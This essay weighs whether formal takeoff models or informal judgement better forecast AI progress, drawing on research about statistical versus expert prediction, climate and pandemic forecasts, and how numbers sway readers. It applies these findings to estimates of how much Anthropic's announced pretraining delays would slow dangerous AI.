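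Nobody can yet test what happens after AI does all the research. While people still do part of the work, progress can accelerate simply because AI takes over more of it, whether r is above or below 1. That source of acceleration ends at full automation, and the forecasts diverge only after that. At the old pace of one doubling every three months, eight doublings of software efficiency would take two years. Davidson and Houlden's model gives much shorter times if software at first advances eight times as fast as before and has no ceiling. If r is 2, the eight doublings take about two months, and by the end each doubling takes less than half as long as the first. If r is 0.7, they take about four months, and by the end each doubling takes twice as long as the first. An observer inside the company could probably tell the two cases apart within a few months of full automation. By then, if r is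 2, the company's software would be 256 times as efficient as it was at full automation.

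## What other fields show about formulas and judgement

No company has yet had AI do all of its research, so nobody can check whether equations or informal judgement better predict what happens once one does. Psychologists have been comparing formulas with experts on other questions since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which a trained person and a formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a student would succeed or a released prisoner would offend again. The person weighed the information in their head, and the formula combined it by a fixed rule. The formula nearly always did at least as well as the person.

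In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between formulas and expert judgement in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By one count, they clearly won 64 of the comparisons, clearly lost 8, and came close to a tie in the other 64. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl stressed how rarely the experts won, putting it at "not more than 5 percent" of the studies. But in nearly half of Grove's comparisons, the formula improved on the experts little or not at all.

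Some apparent wins also depend on how we weigh different kinds of mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) suggests that doctors and diagnostic rules differ mainly in how readily they classify a patient as ill. One method then misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

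### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas often predict better than experts even when they haven't been fitted to past outcomes. Their advantage therefore can't come only from fitting, which no expert can do mentally. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes discussed, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

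| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

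Researchers can imitate a judge with a formula by working out from the judge's own answers how much weight they give each piece of information, then applying those weights to every case. The formula is based only on the judge's own opinions, yet it was more accurate than the average judge in every study because it applies them more consistently. This partly answers the complaint that some takeoff models only restate their authors' guesses, since a consistent restatement can be more accurate than the person who made the guesses. But random weights, with only their signs (positive or negative) fixed in advance, did about as well as the judges' weights, so the judges' sense of how much each factor mattered added almost nothing.

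Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using those features did.

Crude weights work because weighted sums of the same factors tend to be similar even when the weights differ. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Fitted weights do better only when there are many past cases, which Dawes put at 15 or 20 per predictor. They did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, but equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had 90 students and 10 measures.

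Takeoff equations are much more sensitive to their parameter values than Dawes's formulas, because they feed their output back into their input. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the starting value of r can change the first year's progress more than sevenfold. Dawes's formulas were also used for an easier task, ranking many students or patients, and a formula can get the order right while being badly wrong about the amounts. A takeoff forecast has nothing to rank and has to estimate the amount itself.

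### When people override a formula

Meehl allowed one exception to following the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg, the formula should be ignored. However, people think they have found such an exception far more often than they have.

Some of the best evidence comes from courts. In many American cities, an algorithm advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial, and judges may override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so some people know something the formula leaves out. Angelova and colleagues could identify these judges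 only because each had decided many cases.

Evidence from businesses is more favourable to judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies whose planners adjusted a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy, presumably because planners made large changes when they had definite news, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners, had already concluded that the companies adjusted too often.

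By this standard, Lifland had a better reason to adjust his takeoff forecast than to delay his date for automated coding. He adjusted the takeoff forecast because the model left out the automation of chip production, a specific omission like a promotion missing from a sales forecast. He delayed the coding date to allow for undiscovered mistakes. However, planners learn within weeks whether a promotion sold more goods, and Lifland can't check either adjustment that quickly.

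### Experts on politics

Forecasting world politics is more like forecasting AI than hospital prediction is, because its questions are less alike and events often surprise everyone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in political forecasting from 1984 to 2003. According to his summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made 28,000 predictions, were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually did worse than simple extrapolation. A typical question, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or increasing its strength at the next election. Statistical models more elaborate than extrapolation beat the experts by a wide margin.

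The experts did much better than undergraduates, and Collins mentions in their defence that the questions were hard and that they probably answered many of them off the top of their heads. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock rejects the idea that he showed experts to be useless. He thinks they overrate their knowledge on some kinds of question and struggle to beat very simple rules on others.

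Considering detailed scenarios made experts' probabilities inconsistent. When Tetlock asked experts about the break-up of Canada, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. After he divided the outcomes into more specific stories, with election results, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the best forecasters, were the most prone to this error. Someone who reasons about takeoff by imagining detailed scenarios should therefore check that the probabilities still add up to 1, as a simulation's do automatically.

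Tetlock's result supports takeoff models less than it seems to. The winning formula, like the simple methods in the forecasting contests, assumed that things would go on much as before, which is true in most countries in most years. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues that statistics are good for projecting past patterns but bad for predicting fundamental breaks. He recommends models based on theory, in his case game theory, and reports that such models have beaten experts at predicting policy decisions and negotiations. He builds and promotes these models, so he is not neutral. But he can defend them with hundreds of published forecasts, most of them made before the outcome was known, which no takeoff modeller can do.

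There is a little evidence about longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the study mainly shows that judgement about the distant future can have some value.

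### Systems that run only once

Climate models resemble takeoff models more than a formula for predicting grades does, because nobody can rerun the Earth's climate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with it.

A climate projection can fail in two ways. The physics may be wrong, or the modeller may have guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with *forcing*, which is the change in the planet's energy balance that causes it, in watts per square metre. If temperature rises by ΔT while forcing from human activity rises by ΔF, the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide is

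3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

since a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 climate projection. The scenario he called most plausible overestimated warming by about 54 percent, and critics often cite it as a failure. Part of the error came from the scenario's forcing, which grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing. Warming per unit of forcing was roughly 20 percent too high (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

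Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors partly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of the best early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". Correcting for forcing removes this cancellation, which lowered some models' scores. The correction raised Hansen's score, and the average stayed the same.

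Crox's update of Davidson's takeoff model was a similar correction, but Hausfather and colleagues could check their corrected projections against measured temperatures. In a takeoff model, r, the returns to software research, is the closest equivalent to warming per unit of forcing. Researchers can estimate r today, but they know of no physical law that would keep it the same once AI does the research.

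*The Limits to Growth* (1972) shows what can go wrong when a model has no such laws to rely on. It presented results from World3, a simulation built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution are linked by feedback loops. In the standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century and then collapses. The economist William Nordhaus attacked World3's predecessor, World2, because almost no data supported the relationships it assumed. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that World3 did not collapse if they let technology keep improving the supply of resources and the control of pollution. The modellers had in effect decided the outcome when they decided how far technology could improve, much as Davidson and Houlden did with their ceiling.

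Later comparisons with data were more favourable to World3 but did not settle the dispute. In 2008 Graham Turner found that thirty years of data had followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from an updated World3. Of the two that fitted best, one ended in collapse and the other in a much milder decline, and the scenarios had barely begun to diverge. Decades of agreement with the data were therefore little evidence about the collapse, the prediction people cared about most. Takeoff models have the same weakness, because a good fit to data from before full automation is little evidence about what happens afterwards.

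Modellers understood how COVID-19 spread but could not reliably predict how the public would behave. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London calculated that the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, partly because of such figures, so nobody could test the figures directly. In early April the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, in Seattle, forecast about 60,000 American deaths by August, but more than 150,000 people had died by then. The institute had fitted a curve on which deaths fell as quickly as they had risen, and no data from before the peak could have shown that this was wrong.

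Covid-19 forecasts improved once many teams submitted them every week and organisers scored them. Even then, Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that only about two thirds of the American models they evaluated beat a baseline forecast of no change. Errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times those one week ahead. Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared models with human forecasters in Germany and Poland. A crowd of researchers and volunteers predicted cases better than the models did, but the models were better on deaths. Deaths follow recorded cases after a few weeks at a fairly steady rate, which makes them easier to predict with an equation than new cases, which depend on what people and governments do next.

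### How takeoff compares

Takeoff modellers have no past cases of takeoff. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per predictor is for a different kind of formula, but it gives a rough idea of how little data they have. When titotal fitted curves to METR's time horizons, there were fewer than four measurements for each adjustable number. The climate models show that a forecaster can manage without past cases if physics supplies the main relationships. Jones's equation does not supply them for takeoff. It is a reasonable summary of how research by people has gone, and its exponents differ from field to field.

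Forecasters currently get fairly quick feedback, which helps both judgement and models. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later team, won an American intelligence forecasting tournament with trained forecasters who tracked their accuracy, but its questions mostly looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A fast takeoff could be over before forecasters using either judgement or models had learned from their first mistakes. In a slow takeoff they would have years to correct themselves, so models are likely to be most useful when the danger of surprise is smallest.

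Stable trends are what takeoff modellers can least count on, since they are trying to work out how AI will change the trends.

Modellers can answer that judgement is in an even worse position. When told that formulas might fail on important long-range questions, Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. Preferring judgement there would require a reason to think that formulas lose accuracy faster than people do, and in 25 years nobody had given him one. The doctors he described failed at combining information, and people don't get better at that in a new situation. His formulas with equal or random weights also count against the idea that formulas win only because they have been fitted to outcomes.

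Sceptics can now give the reason Dawes asked for, which is that a formula keeps applying the old relationship after it has broken down, while a person may notice a change like the broken leg. They can add that even the equal weights depended indirectly on data, because everyone knew from long experience that students with good grades tend to keep getting them. Nobody has comparable experience of whether a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes up for a shortage of chips.

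The sceptics have the stronger argument where the equations themselves are in doubt. Dawes's results still give forecasters good reason to list the considerations, fix their weights and apply them consistently, instead of forming an overall impression. But there is no reason in those results to think that Davidson and Houlden's 57 percent chance of three years' progress in one year is closer to the truth than the 40 or 75 percent another well-informed person might have guessed.

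## What numbers do to readers and decisions

A forecaster who says 57 percent after running a simulation may persuade more people than one who says 40 percent after thinking hard, even if neither has better evidence. The critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper feared that readers would mistake its formality for evidence. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim on other topics.

### A meaningless equation

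In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a prison record affects job seekers. Half the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence contained an equation, presented as part of a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols could not stand for anything in either abstract.

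| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall gain is modest, less than a quarter of the standard deviation. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology seem to have been unaffected, and their result is precise enough to make a gain as large as 6.6 points unlikely. Only 16 readers had medical degrees, which is too few to tell whether the effect holds for them. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

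Eriksson did not test why the groups differed, but cited a similar result from 2008. Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings, which made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

Many people who read takeoff models have technical training, but it may not protect them from being swayed by the mathematics. Eriksson's technical readers only had to notice that an equation had nothing to do with the subject. The equations in takeoff models do make sense, and the models' weakness is usually a guessed input, which a degree in mathematics does not help anyone recognise. Eriksson also measured how highly people rated the research, not whether they believed its conclusions.

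Prose can also persuade readers more than its evidence justifies. After considering detailed stories, Tetlock's political experts gave probabilities that added up to 1.58 instead of 1. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. If so, removing the equations would have only partly solved the problem.

### What a precise figure conveys

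People also treat precision as a sign of confidence. In experiments published in 2012, the consumer researchers Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz gave people the same quantity in different units, such as one year or 365 days. People judged estimates in finer units to be more accurate, unless they had reason to doubt the speaker. This inference is normally sensible, because someone who says "365 days" in conversation has usually counted. It fails when a computer produces the figure, because it prints as many digits for a guess as for a measurement. Gould and Bostock wrote that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, but they put 126 days in their title.

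Numbers may also lead readers to do needless calculations. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) gave 3,193 people problems that contained numbers but needed no arithmetic. When the problems made more numerical demands, people did more needless arithmetic and gave fewer correct answers.

Leaving out the numbers also discards useful information. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, including Tetlock, analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics. When they rounded the forecasters' probabilities to coarse categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words, the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

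The squared-error score shows where the loss comes from. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Suppose a forecaster rightly believes that an event is 80 percent likely but says only that it is "likely", and readers take this to mean 70 percent. Their expected squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.16 if they had been given the number. The loss is small on one question, but it recurs whenever the forecaster knew more than the word conveyed.

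The loss occurs only if the forecaster can tell 80 percent from 70. Friedman's forecasters soon learned the outcomes of the questions they answered, so they could improve. Nobody has shown that takeoff forecasters can make such fine distinctions about events after full automation. The result is therefore a good reason to use numbers when forecasting next year's benchmarks or revenue, but a much weaker reason to prefer "57 percent" to "a bit more likely than not" for a software intelligence explosion.

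### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's strongest objection to the April 2025 timelines model was that people were basing life decisions on it. titotal advised them to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid anything that could "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong.

JWS, the commenter who had cited Samuelson's Soviet forecasts, offered another warning from economics. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, linked high government debt to low growth, and European politicians used it to justify spending cuts. A spreadsheet error left five of the paper's 20 countries out of an average. Critics reported the error in 2013, after governments had made many of the cuts. The paper's formality may have helped it persuade people, but it also let other economists find the mistake, which would have been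 very hard to do with a finance minister's intuition.

Michelle Ma, who writes about AI governance, accepted titotal's technical criticisms but not the advice. She argued that far more people are doing nothing about AI than are overreacting to it. She considered the life changes she found people making, such as saving less for a few years or delaying having children, reasonable precautions that would do no irreversible harm if AGI came late. Like Epstein, she pointed out that someone who carries on as before is also relying on an unstated model.

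Ma doubted that any one policy plan could suit every timeline. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might seek influence with the present government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work poorly in both cases. Waiting for a better model is still a choice, because the chance to act early may be gone by the time the model arrives. Ma admitted that false alarms could be especially harmful in governance, where they damage the credibility of the people who raise them.

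Lifland largely agreed with titotal that people should avoid actions that would ruin them if AGI came late. He added that this advice is hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely different arrival dates are.

How much the quality of the model matters depends on the decision. If an action requires a sacrifice c and brings a benefit b only if AGI comes soon, it is worth taking when the probability of AGI coming soon exceeds c/b. In June 2025 Lifland put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at about 25 to 40 percent, and thought that even a firm sceptic about superexponential growth should put it above 10 percent. A precaution with a benefit twenty times the sacrifice is worthwhile above 5 percent, so both should take it without needing to settle their dispute about growth. If the benefit is only five times the sacrifice, the threshold is 20 percent, and whether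 to take the precaution depends on who is right. titotal's warning applies best to decisions of the second kind, such as giving up a career that would be hard to resume, while most of Ma's examples are closer to the first.

### Should such probabilities guide governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to a different use of numbers, which is basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A forecaster could derive such an estimate from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record or theory exists, and that nobody can check whether the judgement is any good. They call attaching a number to that judgement "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look like measurement.

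In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal illustrates the lack of a historical record by comparing AI with terrorism. Researchers can extrapolate from past terrorist attacks to rarer and larger ones. Deaths caused by AI are too few to show a trend, and even if there were one, it would describe present AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who state probabilities can be held to account, because others can see who forecasts AI progress well. On this view, probabilities should supplement scenarios and verbal predictions in policy debates. The usual further reply is that officials who ignore explicit probabilities will still act on implicit ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments do not worry much about alien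 invasions. That policy rests on a judgement that invasions are very unlikely, although nobody has put a number on it. One reader of their essay pointed out that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it is also too uncertain to support a confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary.

These replies show that officials can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is, but don't show that any particular number is reliable. Accountability also works poorly for a catastrophe that would happen at most once. It works better for takeoff forecasts, because people can check what they imply about the next few months. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against a law that depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent or 10 percent, and weaker against using a takeoff model to compare two policies.

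### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic's latest delay prompted one such use. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thought the true delay was slightly longer.

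Modellers get such a figure by comparing simulated futures with and without the delay. They can be uncertain by years about when AI will become dangerous and still get a difference of a few days, because most of what moves that date affects both futures alike. But any mistake in the model's structure also affects both futures, and it does not show up in the spread of the results.

The assumption that matters most is that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and use the improvements when training starts in January. What they lose is the extra help that the new model would have given them, which arrives six weeks late. A much simplified version of the calculation is

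delay = 42 days × (1 − s)

where s is the pace of research with the old model as a share of what it would be with the new one.

| Pace of research with the old model (s) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 94% | 2.5 days |
| 80% | 8 days |
| 50% | 3 weeks |
| 0% (research stops) | 6 weeks |

The published figure therefore applies to a new model that would speed up research only slightly more than the old one does. If the new model were much better, the delay would be longer. Researchers would also lose its help some months from now, when training would have finished, and AI may be doing more of the research by then.

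A prose argument could have conveyed nearly all of this by stating that Anthropic is postponing a training run but not its research, so it will probably lose days rather than weeks. Readers would have seen the reason along with the result, and someone who expected a large leap would have known which step to dispute.

The figure also covers only the postponed training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter stressed that these moves made the announcement more than a delay. Another wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks refining recently trained models anyway, in which case the delay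 might change nothing.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in comparison with the lead that one American company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. The AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. The two claims are compatible because a company can release a model six weeks late and lose real ground to its competitors while its research hardly slows down.

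The model is more useful for comparing this delay with Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept to this throughout takeoff, the wait would recur with every improved model. Lifland estimates a delay of weeks, even though the wait sounds like the smaller concession. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a similar estimate in two sentences. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control and that progress would stop during each wait, then multiplied 6 by 14 to get 84 days.

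| Source | What the 14-day waits postpone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AI that can do all AI research | about 2 weeks |
| Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 37 days |
| Häggström | AI beyond Anthropic's control | 84 days |

Häggström's answer is the largest mainly because he assumed that research stops during each wait, which he knew was generous to Anthropic. He also thought that six generations might be far too many, and with three his method gives 42 days. The simulations add an estimate of how much research continues during the waits. All four figures support his complaint that the promise gains less than three months.

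### Presenting a forecast

Häggström's estimate is easy to judge because the assumptions come before the answer. Modellers can do the same by putting the decisive assumption in the sentence that gives the result: "If research continues at nearly its usual pace, the delay is a matter of days." People who read only a headline or a summary will then see the assumption. This matters most for readers without technical training, because Eriksson found that they are impressed by equations, and they are the least likely to study an appendix.

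A range helps only if readers know what it covers. "A median of 2 to 3 days" describes only the middle of the distribution, but readers can mistake it for the range of likely outcomes. Lifland says his medians for the waiting periods are highly uncertain and come from wide distributions. Giving the 10th and 90th percentiles next to each median would show readers how wide those distributions are.

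Modellers should round a result until reasonable changes to the inputs no longer alter it. Larsen and Dean (2026) do this well in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where they "roughly estimate" that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Readers would have learned nothing more from a figure of 371 days. Modellers should still put the unrounded figures in a public file, where other forecasters can score them and find out whether the extra digits contained any information.

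A single probability may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risk, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of quantifying uncertainty that don't require a probability. The table of values for s in the Anthropic delay is a simple example. It assigns no probability to any row, but an official can still see from it that the answer depends on how much better the next model will be.

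Larsen and Dean's proposal has interactive graphs, and Lifland links to a page where readers can explore a simulated future. Such tools let skeptical readers test an assumption without writing code. They also discourage the needless arithmetic that Lawson and colleagues observed. A reader told only that six weeks of delay gains two or three days might conclude that a year gains about three weeks. That would be wrong if the old model fell further behind the longer the company waited. A reader who could lengthen the delay in an interactive tool would see whether it did.
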